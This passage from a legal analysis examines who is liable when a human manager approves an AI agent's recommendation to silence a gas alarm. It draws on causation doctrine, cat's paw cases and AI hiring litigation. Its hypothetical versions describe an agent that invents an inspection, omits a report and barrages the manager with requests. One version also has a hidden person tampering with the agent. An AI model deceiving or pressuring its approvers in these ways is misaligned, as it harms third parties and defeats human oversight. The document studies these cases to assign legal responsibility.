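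German law goes further and can treat a manipulator as a perpetrator even when the person manipulated is also guilty. In the Cat King case, decided by the Federal Court of Justice in 1988, a woman and a man convinced a gullible police officer that an evil being called the Cat King threatened humanity. The woman hated her former lover's wife, and the pair told the officer that millions of people would die unless he killed the wife as a sacrifice. He stabbed her, but she survived. The officer knew that he was trying to kill a person but believed he was justified. The court held that he could have avoided this mistake, so he was guilty of attempted murder. It also held the manipulators guilty as perpetrators who had acted through him, because they had deliberately created his delusion and used it to start and steer the attack.

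The building's manager would be in a similar position if the contractor's agent falsely claimed that the alarm's electronics were about to ignite gas in the basement and kill everyone in the block. The manager might then silence the alarm, knowing that three tenants would probably be poisoned, without making a simple phone call that would have exposed the lie. Even if that made the manager fully responsible for the tenants' injuries, the German approach could still treat the contractor as a perpetrator who used the manager as an instrument.

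The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, adopts a similar principle. Article 25(3)(a) covers a person who commits a crime through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". In Coco's example of corrupted targeting data, the specialist could therefore be a perpetrator even if the enemy commander had ignored clear warnings about the system and was also guilty. The court deals only with crimes such as genocide and war crimes, so the tenants could not rely on the article.

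Common-law systems resist this approach partly because they tend to treat a free and informed act as belonging to the person who does it. The Law Commission would not count someone as an innocent intermediary even if they committed theft because a gangster had threatened to cut off their child's fingers. That person has a defence but knows what they are doing, so the gangster is an accomplice. It is also hard to decide how much control makes a manipulator a perpetrator. Even some German scholars object that a person cannot be both fully responsible and somebody else's tool.

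The distinction also matters less in England, where an accomplice can receive the same sentence as the main offender. In a 2012 case about joint perpetrators, Adrian Fulford, a British judge at the International Criminal Court, objected to borrowing a German test of control over the crime, because German law ties sentencing ranges to a defendant's role and the court's statute does not.

English prosecutors do not have to prove which role a defendant played. In an 1846 case, two men encouraged each other to race their carts along a road, and one cart killed a man. Nobody could prove whose cart it was, but both men could be guilty of manslaughter, since each had either struck the victim or encouraged the other driver. Likewise, if a jury was sure that the contractor had either used an innocent manager or encouraged a guilty one, it could convict without deciding which.

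## Intervening acts and whether an approval breaks the chain of causation

Suppose the three poisoned tenants sue the developer of the building's agent. The developer's lawyers might reply that the agent only made a recommendation, and that a human being who was free to refuse decided to switch off the alarm. Set out in full, the defence is:

1. A free, deliberate and informed human act ends the legal responsibility of anyone who acted earlier.
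2. The manager's approval was such an act.
3. So the developer did not legally cause the tenants' injuries, even if its agent was a but-for cause of them.

Lawyers call the later act an intervening act, or *novus actus interveniens*, and say that it breaks the chain of causation. This defence is more useful to the developer than to the company that runs the flats, because the company would be vicariously liable for a careless manager anyway.

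### The source of the rule

The rule about free, deliberate and informed acts comes from *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) explains that they started from how people talk about causes outside the law. A fire needs oxygen, but people normally say a short circuit or a dropped cigarette caused it. Hart and Honoré concluded that people pick out either something abnormal or a free and deliberate human act as the cause. A free choice can count as the cause even when it was entirely predictable.

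Hart and Honoré also require the later person to intend "to exploit the situation created by the first", as a burglar does by entering through a door that somebody else has broken. The manager did not want anyone to breathe gas and was not exploiting anything, so under Hart and Honoré's wording the developer's defence fails in all six versions of the gas alarm case.

The House of Lords used a broader rule in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed the syringe to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The Lords held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter in such a case if the person who died was "a fully-informed and responsible adult". *Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, quotes their reasoning that the law generally treats informed adults of sound mind as able to decide for themselves, so one person does not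 cause another to do something that the other voluntarily and knowingly chooses to do. This version of the rule suits the developer better because it covered Bosque, who meant to take heroin but not to die or to exploit anything Kennedy had done. But the same passage lists exceptions, including duress, deception and mistake.

### Autonomy and its critics

The Lords relied partly on a 1989 article by the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams. Williams wrote that if I give you reasons to do something, urge you to do it and tell you it is your duty, I may make you much more likely to do it, but I do not cause you to do it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. On this view, an AI agent that recommends an action and argues for it does not cause a person to approve it.

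Williams accepted that scientists can study the causes of human behaviour, but argued that responsibility passes to an adult who knows what they are doing and whom the earlier person has not put under pressure. Williams also argued that if encouraging a crime counted as causing it, everyone who encouraged one would be a main offender, and the law would not need a separate category of accomplice.

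*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, disputes this. It argues that an accomplice's influence can also be causal, in which case the special rules on accomplices adjust the accomplice's responsibility and need not supply a missing causal link. The article also finds that the rule fits the decided cases badly. When a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer shoots the hostage, the gunman remains responsible for the death, even though the officer's shot was voluntary enough to make the police liable for negligence. A heroin user craving the next dose is also a poor example of someone choosing freely.

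*R v Wallace* is closer to a case of approval. The defendant poured acid over her former lover as he slept, leaving him in constant pain. He later asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where doctors assessed his request, found that it met the legal conditions and ended his life. Their decision was about as deliberate and informed as an approval can be. The Court of Appeal nevertheless held that a jury could find that the defendant had caused his death, if his suicide was a reasonably foreseeable result of the attack. The jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

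*Novus Actus and Beyond* develops the philosopher Joel Feinberg's alternative to Hart and Honoré's rule. Feinberg compared influencing people to pulling a trigger. If a slight nudge is enough to make someone act, the explanation lies mostly in that person, but if it takes an extraordinary push, the act also belongs to whoever pushed. He added that the more "expectable" a person's behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the chain of causation.

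These two ideas conflict when an approver accepts almost everything. The manager's habit of clicking "approve" makes the approval easy to trigger, which suggests that the manager is responsible, but it also makes the approval predictable, which suggests that the developer is. The article resolves the conflict for cases where the earlier party knowingly exploits a weakness, because that party stays responsible however little prompting the approval took. The conflict remains for most developers, who know that people over-trust AI systems but don't set out to exploit it.

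### Approvers who are deceived, mistaken or under pressure

In version C, the agent falsely stated that an engineer had inspected the alarm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* says that we naturally describe someone who coerces or deceives another person as causing that person's act, but not someone who merely advises. The manager's decision was still real even though it rested on a falsehood, as the Supreme Court said of Fiona Philipp's payments, and the developer might rely on this. But under *Kennedy* the decision must also be informed, and the manager was wrong about the one fact that seemed to make approval safe.

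In version B, the agent left out the report that the alarm was sound. It matters less here whether a machine can deceive anyone, because mistake is an exception even without deception. The manager in version A was also mistaken about the alarm, although the agent described its evidence fairly. The approval therefore does not break the chain of causation in either version, but in version A the tenants still have to show that the developer was at fault.

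The falsehood must still be influencing the manager when the manager approves the action. *Causation in (Criminal) Law* (Simester, 2017) contrasts two stabbings. In *R v Smith* (1959), people dropped the victim twice on the way to a medical station, where he received the wrong treatment. The wound was still bleeding when he died, so his attacker was guilty of murder. In *R v Jordan* (1956), the wound had largely healed when "palpably wrong" treatment killed the victim, so the attacker had not caused the death. Similarly, if the manager found out that no engineer had come but approved switching off the alarm anyway because residents were complaining about the noise, the false statement would no longer explain the approval.

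Courts have interpreted the idea of an uninformed decision broadly. In *R v Field*, the defendant won an older man's affection, secretly drugged him for months to make him doubt his sanity, and then encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky. The man died from the alcohol combined with a sedative. He knew he was drinking whisky, but the Court of Appeal accepted that his decision was uninformed because he did not know the defendant wanted it to kill him. *Novus Actus and Beyond* finds this unconvincing because the defendant's motive did not change what the man was drinking. It would rely instead on the long manipulation and the intention to kill. The defence in version F fails under either explanation. The manager did not know that somebody had set up the agent to obtain the approval, and if that person wanted the tenants hurt, they cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the manager they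 used.

Version D is harder because the agent kept repeating its request. Williams thought that urging somebody to act does not cause the act, but he made an exception for acts done under "intimidation or other pressure or stress" created by the earlier person. Five polite messages in a week are urging, whereas a message every two minutes while the manager is dealing with a flood seems more like stress. The developer's case under *Kennedy* is strongest if the manager gives in despite doubts, because that manager resembles Bosque, who took heroin knowing it was dangerous. But Bosque risked his own life, and respect for people's freedom to decide for themselves is a weaker reason to protect a supplier when the decision puts others at risk.

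### Later carelessness in negligence law

*Kennedy* was a criminal case, but the tenants are claiming compensation. Simester argues that the rules on intervening acts may legitimately differ between crime and civil wrongs. In negligence, they protect the developer less.

According to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *Novus actus* (2023), a leading English textbook, *Clerk & Lindsell on Torts*, says there is no precise test and suggests four questions:

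- Did the later act reduce the original wrong to mere history?
- Was the later act deliberate or wholly unreasonable?
- Was it foreseeable?
- Was it wholly independent of the defendant, or did the defendant have some responsibility for it?

Ordinary carelessness by a professional often does not break the chain of causation. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2002), an employee injured her knee at work, and a surgeon negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The employer still had to pay for all the damage from the fall and 25% of the damage from the amputation. In *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group* (2011), a GP referred a patient late and argued that the hospital would have treated the patient negligently anyway. Lord Neuberger said that when two parties are negligent in turn, the fact that the second could have prevented the damage "by no means automatically exonerates" the first. A manager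 who trusts the agent too readily makes the same sort of mistake as the surgeon in *Webb*, and a more predictable one.

American courts have moved in the same direction, according to *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a student note in the *Texas Law Review*. They used to ask whether a later act was a "superseding cause", and often held that any deliberate wrong was one. Most now ask only whether the act was foreseeable. In *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, injuring a worker. The contractor, which had not secured the site properly, could be liable without having foreseen exactly how the accident would happen. Likewise, the developer need not have foreseen that its agent would invent an inspection if it could have foreseen that the agent might mislead an approver somehow.

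The note predicts that an intervening act will usually reduce an AI developer's share of the damages without removing its liability. It also describes a case in which an intervening act did remove liability. In *Braun v. New Hope Township*, a farmer knocked down a "road closed" sign, and the township learned of this and put the sign back in the wrong place. When an accident happened a month later, the farmer was not liable. In the building example, the AI developer could make a similar argument if the company had discovered the invented inspections, taken on the job of filtering them out and done it badly.

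### When the approval is the very risk

Some duties exist to guard against what another person might do. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential American summary of the law, if the likelihood that a third person will act in a certain way is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent, that act does not excuse the defendant, whether it is innocent, negligent or criminal. Judge Richard Posner gave the example of a zoo that lets a tiger escape and then blames the tiger for the mauling. A California appeal court quoted section 449 in *Reenders v. City of Ontario* (1977), as excerpted on the legal research site Alexi. The Supreme Court of California had already approved an earlier version, together with section 447, which says that a third person's negligence is no excuse if the defendant should have realised that someone might act that way.

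English law has the same principle. CLIC, a Hong Kong legal information site, illustrates it with a decorator who leaves a customer's door unlocked and is liable when a thief walks in. The strongest authority is *Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis v Reeves* (1999), in which Martin Lynch, whom the police knew to be a suicide risk, hanged himself in his cell using a door hatch they had left open. The trial judge held that Lynch's deliberate act was the sole cause of death (O'Hanlon, *Wednesday Law Report*, 1999), but the House of Lords disagreed. Lord Hoffmann said it was self-contradictory to give the police a duty to prevent a suicide and then hold that the suicide meant their carelessness had not caused the death. The court found that both Lynch and the police had caused the death, so it halved the damages.

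When an approver trusts the agent too much, the approval probably doesn't break the chain of causation, because the risk of such an approval is what made the earlier conduct careless. In the gas alarm case, a bad recommendation can hurt the tenants only if somebody accepts it. If it was careless to release an agent that invents inspections, the reason is that an approver might believe one. The same reasoning applies to sending a manager sixty requests in a morning, since the manager might stop reading them. The developer could hardly call over-trust unforeseeable, because the EU AI Act names automation bias.

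The law should encourage developers to insist on trained approvers, who make their products safer, and it can do so even if an approval doesn't break the chain of causation. The court can count the review in the developer's favor earlier, when it decides whether the developer was careless at all. Reasonable care depends on how likely and serious the harm is, and on the burden of preventing it. Effective review makes harm less likely, so the developer may have done enough. Weak review counts for less, and volunteers using a conventional approval prompt stopped fewer than half of the unsafe requests.

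*Reeves* also has limits. Lord Hoffmann said it is "unusual" to have a duty to protect people from harm that others cause deliberately. The developer's duty would cover approvals that result from ordinary over-trust, but probably not approval by a manager who could smell gas in the corridor or who wanted the tenants gone.

### Doctors as learned intermediaries

The best precedent for developers comes from prescription drugs. Under the learned intermediary rule, which most American states follow, a drug maker can meet its usual duty to warn about a drug's risks by adequately warning the doctor who prescribes it, rather than each patient. A federal appeals court gave the rule its name in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966). The reasoning is that doctors know their patients, can weigh the risks for each one and control access to the drug.

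This rule determines whom the maker must warn. It does not treat the prescription as an intervening act, but the result is often the same, because a patient whose doctor ignored a good warning can generally sue only the doctor. Even if the warning was poor, the maker may win by showing that the doctor already knew about the risk.

The rule does not protect a maker whose drug was contaminated, and courts have limited it in other ways that matter for AI agents. In *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), a case about a ruptured breast implant, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a maker can rely on the doctor only if the doctor's knowledge of the risks is close to its own. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), an American court refused to apply the rule to a mass polio vaccination clinic, because no doctor was making individual decisions there. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), California's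 highest court let a jury find that a company had promoted an antibiotic so heavily that its printed warnings lost their effect, and held that the doctor's careless prescription did not break the chain of causation.

The facilities manager would need to know roughly what the developer knows, including how often the agent invents inspections. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would not be enough. A manager with sixty requests to get through also works in conditions more like the vaccination clinic than a doctor's surgery. The persistent agent in version D resembles the overactive sales force in *Stevens*, except that it argues again for every approval. Nobody asked the tenants about the alarm, whereas patients can discuss a drug with their doctor and refuse it.

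The comparison works much better if the approver is a qualified gas engineer who is fully informed of the agent's known faults and receives only a few requests a day. A developer that sold its agent only on those terms would have a good argument that it should not be held responsible for the engineer's mistake.

### How people assign cause and blame

Judges often say they decide legal causation by common sense. Critics such as the legal scholar Jane Stapleton call this "an empty slogan", but Summers argues that judges may be using the same principles as everyone else, and that psychologists can find out what those principles are. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied these principles in five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants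 read about a hacked bank and rated each party from 0 to 100 for causing the loss and for blame.

In most of the experiments, a user instructed an AI system, which then hacked the bank. With an approval, the AI makes a recommendation before the human decides. Only the third experiment had this order, with an AI system instructing a person who then did the hacking. The table compares average ratings from the second and third experiments.

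| What happened | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human told AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human told AI to make money, and AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI told human to hack the bank | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI told human to make money, and human chose hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

When one party proposed the hack and the other carried it out, participants saw the human as more of a cause and more to blame, in either role. When the first party only asked for money, participants assigned more of both cause and blame to whoever chose to hack. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system that follows instructions as having little freedom to deviate, while a human can always refuse.

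The manager's position is closest to the third row, because the agent proposed the specific action. That suggests people would see the manager as the main cause but still regard the agent as relevant. But the comparison probably overstates the manager's share. The person in the experiment knew that hacking a bank was wrong, while the manager thought the alarm was broken, and none of the experiments included a human whom the AI had deceived. The manager also only approved the action, whereas the person in the experiment did the hacking.

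The fourth experiment returned to the original order and added a developer who had either ignored a worrying safety test or never run one. Participants rated the developer as highly causal either way. The user's ratings fell, especially when the AI had chosen to hack, but the AI's hardly changed. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI system into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the system had chosen the hack, the user's causal rating was 25, compared with 51 for the undivided system. How much people blame an approver may therefore depend on how many other parties they hear about. A jury that knows only about the agent and the manager may be harsher on the manager than one that also knows what the developer did.

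### The rules applied to the six versions

| Version | Was the approval free, deliberate and informed? | Does it break the chain in negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| A: reasonable error | No, the manager was mistaken about the alarm. | No, but the developer may not have been careless. |
| B: omitted report | No, the manager lacked a crucial fact. | No |
| C: false inspection | No, the manager believed a false statement. | No |
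| D: repeated requests | Arguably yes, if the manager had doubts and gave in | Probably not, because people foreseeably give in |
| E: unread report | Probably not, because the manager never learned what it said | Probably not, unless ignoring it was wholly unreasonable |
| F: hidden person | No, the manager did not know about the plan. | No, but that person's tampering might. |

In version B, there is a chain of causation to break only if the missing report would have changed the manager's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that advice can contribute to a decision even when nobody can prove that the person would have decided differently without it, but a court applying the ordinary test would require that proof.

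In version E, the developer could argue that a manager who ignores a report on the screen has chosen to be ignorant, which is a good reason to blame the manager. But *Kennedy* depends on what a person actually knew, and a manager who did not open the report still thought the alarm was faulty. If the manager had read that the alarm was working and switched it off anyway, the approval would very likely break the chain under *Kennedy*, and quite possibly in negligence too. But people often leave attachments unopened, and a developer can foresee that.

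The developer's strongest defence in negligence is in Version F, where the intervening act is the secret tampering, not the approval. The tampering was deliberate and may have been hard to foresee. The developer would lose this defence if it had left a known weakness that let outsiders give the agent instructions, because it would then be in the same position as the decorator who left the door unlocked.

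Meta responded to its March incident by pointing to the employee who followed the agent's advice, but that response is weak under both rules. The employee acted freely and deliberately, but the decision was not informed in the sense that *Kennedy* requires, because knowing that an adviser is a machine is different from knowing that its advice is wrong. In negligence, it is easy to foresee that an engineer will act on an answer posted to the company's own technical forum. If the exposure had harmed a user, Meta would probably have been liable even for the employee's own carelessness, because it was the employer.

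## Liability for a tainted recommendation to an innocent decision-maker

Under the American employment law doctrine of cat's paw liability, an employer can be liable for discrimination even if the person who made the decision was unbiased. For example, a supervisor might dislike an employee for an unlawful reason, such as race or military service, and give a dishonest, damning report to an unbiased manager, who believes it and dismisses the employee. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire. The cat burns its paws, and the monkey takes the chestnuts. The doctrine resembles innocent agency in criminal law, but it results in the employer paying damages.

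### A biased report and an unbiased manager

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the rule in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and a member of the Army Reserve, which took him away one weekend a month and two to three weeks a year. The evidence, viewed in the light most favourable to Staub, showed that his supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented this and asked a colleague to help her "get rid of him", and that her boss, Michael Korenchuk, shared her hostility.

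In January 2004 Mulally gave Staub a written warning for leaving his work area, under a rule that Staub said did not exist. The warning required him to report to her or Korenchuk whenever he had no patients. In April Korenchuk told Linda Buck, the head of human resources, that Staub had left his desk without informing a supervisor, though Staub said he had left a voicemail. Buck read his personnel file and dismissed him for ignoring the warning. When Staub complained that Mulally had invented the grounds for the warning, Buck consulted another personnel officer but did not ask Mulally about the complaint.

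Nobody claimed that Buck was hostile to reservists. A jury awarded Staub $57,640, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because Buck had not relied blindly on the two supervisors. She had also read the file and spoken to a colleague who complained that Staub was often unavailable. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that the employer is liable if three things are true:

1. A supervisor does something out of hostility to the employee's military service.
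2. The supervisor intends it to bring about an adverse decision, such as dismissal.
3. It is a proximate cause of that decision, which is the American term for a legal cause.

The hospital argued that Buck's own judgement broke the causal link between the supervisors' acts and the dismissal. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the court, rejected this argument under the general law of civil wrongs. An injury can have several proximate causes, so an earlier person's act can still be one of them even when the decision-maker uses judgement. A later cause displaces an earlier one only if it has an independent origin and was not foreseeable. Buck's decision did not displace the supervisors' acts, because it was the result they wanted.

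Scalia also saw that the hospital's argument would let an employer protect itself by giving the final decision on a dismissal to an isolated official who reads the file first, even though that official would normally rely on supervisors' reports. A company could likewise protect itself by having a person approve an AI agent's recommendations on a screen.

### When a separate investigation is enough

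The hospital also argued that an independent investigation should protect the employer, but the court refused to make that a fixed rule. An employer escapes liability if it proves that its investigation led to the dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased report. But the report may remain a cause if the investigator takes it into account without establishing that the dismissal was justified apart from it. Buck's review had this weakness, because the file she checked contained Mulally's warning and the second document she consulted came from the same source.

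The Tenth Circuit applied the exception in *Lobato v. New Mexico Environment Department* (2013), holding that an employer is not liable on this theory if it did not rely on any facts from the biased person, even if that person was the first to report the misconduct. A biased tip can therefore start an inquiry without tainting it, provided the employer finds its own evidence.

In *Vasquez v. Empress Ambulance Service* (2016), by contrast, the Second Circuit let Andrea Vasquez's claim proceed because her employer's own negligence may have allowed a colleague's motive to lead to her dismissal. *Staub* had left open whether an employer is liable for the actions of a biased colleague who is not a supervisor. According to Vasquez's complaint, the colleague sent her a sexual photograph and then doctored text messages to make it look as if she had welcomed it. She offered to show the company her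 phone, but it refused to look and dismissed her.

Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the decision against Staub had to be reversed, but thought the majority's rule was unfair to careful employers. He wrote that a judge who believes a witness does not delegate the decision to that witness. Alito would hold the employer responsible if the decision-maker rubber-stamped the recommendation or ignored a warning that it might be biased, but not if the decision-maker investigated reasonably and found too little evidence to dispute it. Scalia replied that a supervisor differs from a witness because the employer gave the supervisor authority. If the investigation relies on the supervisor's facts, the employer has in effect delegated the fact-finding to the supervisor.

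In practice, liability depends on whether the decision-maker relied on the tainted input or reached the result from other evidence. An investigator can list the facts behind the decision, trace each one to its source, remove those that came from the tainted source, and see whether the rest would have led to the same result. Counting the documents consulted is not enough.

### What carries over to an AI agent

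The causal part of *Staub* applies well to AI agents because it rests on general principles that do not require a human to have written the tainted report. Scalia's point about delegated fact-finding may even fit an AI agent better than a supervisor, since the company that runs the flats brought in its agent to read the records. A manager who checks the recommendation by asking the agent again, or by opening a maintenance history that the agent compiled, has done no more than Buck did.

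An AI agent that leaves out a report does not meet the requirement of a biased person, because it has no unlawful motive and, in law, no intention. Staub argued that the supervisors' hostility was enough even if they had not meant to get him dismissed. The court disagreed, and said it would not be enough for the dismissal to be a foreseeable consequence of their reports. By the same reasoning, the company's wish for fewer false alarms does not make the agent's omission intentional.

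*Staub* also depends on the employer being liable for its supervisor's acts, but in England nobody is vicariously liable for software. The tenants would therefore have to show that the company was careless in delegating the fact-finding, perhaps because it had no second source of information about safety equipment.

The doctrine applies directly when a biased supervisor uses the agent. Suppose a supervisor tells a personnel agent to collect every late arrival by a reservist but leave out the approved absences. The agent recommends dismissal, and an unsuspecting director approves it. The agent has only passed the supervisor's report to the director. If the hidden person in version F were an outsider, *Staub* would not make the company liable, because the company is not responsible for what outsiders do.

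### AI hiring tools in court

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes hiring software, rather than the employers he had applied to. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with companies that use the software. He says he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), a federal district court in California considered whether a software vendor could be liable for this kind of discrimination. The relevant statutes cover employers and "any agent" of an employer, in the older legal sense of a representative. Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent, even though software did the sorting, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers let its tools reject or advance candidates. By contrast, a spreadsheet maker would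 not be liable if an employer used its program to filter out everyone over forty, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

Lin also raised a hypothetical with the same structure as a cat's paw case, in which a vendor knowingly supplies a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college to employers who don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that it seemed nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be.

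Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination failed because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. Knowing about a discriminatory effect is not enough. His claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that fall more heavily on a protected group, survived. The case therefore does not extend *Staub* to software, since the surviving claims rely on a different rule that does not require intent, much as the tenants' claim would if they sued for negligence.

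In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join the case as a group. Her order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* describes a tool that rates each applicant's match with a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Such a label gives a recruiter very little to check. In March 2026 she held that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants, as HR Dive reports. She later refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page.

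The applicants lost a dispute over evidence in May 2026, when a magistrate judge ruled that legal privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. But in June Lin let claims under California law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* explains that Workday's liability under this law depends on its own conduct, not on its customers' liability.

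On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse to certify the case as a class action and to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. The hospital made a similar argument about Buck, which the Supreme Court refused to accept as a general rule.

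Workday's point about evidence is stronger. It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the great majority of the 15,000. It adds that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Equal rejection rates might mean that the features made no difference, but Workday compares only the kinds of outcome, and employers reject or ignore plenty of applicants without AI. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

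### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that this right can apply even when a human has the final say.

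SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives banks and other businesses a score predicting whether someone will repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

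The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because lenders generally do not have the information. The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or authorization by a law with suitable safeguards.

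The court set no threshold for "draws strongly". It relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, this factual finding makes the score a decision. An investigator therefore has to show what usually happens after an adverse score. One refused loan proves very little, since the bank might have refused it anyway.

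Even a pattern of agreement is ambiguous, because an approver may agree with most recommendations after checking them properly. Suppose again that 10 in every 1,000 requests are unsafe and that approvers behave like Hossain and colleagues' volunteers. They would approve about 91% of all requests with the conventional prompt and 85% with the consequence screen. Those rates look similar, even though the volunteers with the consequence screen approved less than half as many unsafe requests. Cases where the recommendation was wrong, or where other evidence contradicted it, are more revealing. An investigator who wants to know whether an approver was exercising judgement should look for them, although the CJEU did not require this.

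### The tests applied to versions B and E

Neither rule directly covers the gas alarm, because nobody lost a job and the alarm's signals are not a profile of a person. Both tests can still help determine how much the manager's approval added to the agent's recommendation.

In version B, all the manager's evidence came from the agent, which had left out the report that the alarm was sound. Without the agent's account, the manager had no grounds for switching off the alarm, so the manager relied on the tainted input. The answer would be different if the manager had phoned the inspection contractor and acted on the contractor's mistaken statement that the alarm was faulty. Rereading the agent's earlier messages would not count as a separate investigation.

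In version E, the manager's decision still rested on the agent's recommendation, because the manager did not use the report the agent supplied. The developer might argue that the report gave the manager independent evidence, but Buck's failure to ask Mulally about the warning did not excuse the hospital. It is less clear that the agent's recommendation was tainted, since the agent disclosed the report. Attaching a contrary report without mentioning its finding is close to the omission in B, but the agent may simply have misread it.

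Under Alito's narrower approach, the company would be responsible in E because the report arguably put the manager on notice that the recommendation might be wrong, and the manager did not follow it up. In B, nothing put the manager on notice, so the company would be responsible only if the manager was rubber-stamping the agent's requests.

The SCHUFA test depends on the manager's history, not on where the report was. Suppose the agent made 40 requests to switch off safety equipment in a year and the manager approved 39. In both versions, the agent was in effect making the decisions. If the manager instead refused 10, mostly after sending an engineer to look, the recommendations were closer to advice. The approval in E would then look like a lapse by someone who normally checked, which is a reason to put more of the blame on the manager. In B, the same history helps both the manager and the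 tenants. Someone who usually follows up contrary evidence would probably have acted on the missing report, so its omission probably made the difference.

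## Dividing liability among approver, deployer and developer

The three poisoned tenants may have good claims against more than one party. The developer may have been careless in releasing an agent that leaves out reports, the company in letting one click silence a gas alarm, and the manager in clicking. One party's carelessness rarely stops another's from being a legal cause of the harm, so a court has to decide which parties must pay the tenants, and then how they share the cost.

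### One injury, several defendants

In England, when several defendants wrongfully cause the same indivisible injury, each owes the victim the full amount. The tenants could sue the company alone and collect all £300,000 from it, though they can't collect twice. The company could then claim a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The court divides the cost as it finds just and equitable, considering how blameworthy each party was and how much its conduct contributed to the damage. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the company pays the full amount. In many American states, each defendant pays only its own percentage, so the victim loses a bankrupt defendant's share.

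Contributory negligence is a different rule, under which a court reduces a claimant's damages if the claimant's own carelessness helped cause their injury. The tenants did nothing wrong and are not answerable for the manager, so the manager's carelessness does not reduce their £300,000. It would reduce the company's damages if the company sued the developer for its own losses, such as rent on the empty flats, because the company is answerable for its manager.

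The manager is personally liable for negligence too, but the employer or its insurer nearly always pays. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords held that an employer could recover its loss from its own careless lorry driver. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or committed wilful misconduct. The manager's share of the blame therefore matters mainly for workplace discipline, professional regulation and criminal charges, and a finding that the manager was mostly responsible could end their career even if they pay no damages.

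### The UK statement of July 2026

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final, non-binding statement on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not cover deliberate harm, data protection or public authorities' use of AI, as Whittaker notes.

The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between the companies that build and use AI. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes firms that build applications as the "squeezed middle", because their customers may hold them liable while the supplier of the underlying model refuses to share the cost. But a contract between the developer and the company cannot take away the claims of tenants who never signed it.

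Without a contract, an injured person usually has to sue in negligence. The Taskforce follows the rule that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system, and in the gas alarm case the result is odd. If a human assistant had read the records and carelessly left out the inspection report, the company would owe the tenants damages even if it had chosen and trained the assistant well. Because an AI agent left it out, the tenants have to prove that the company or the developer was itself careless.

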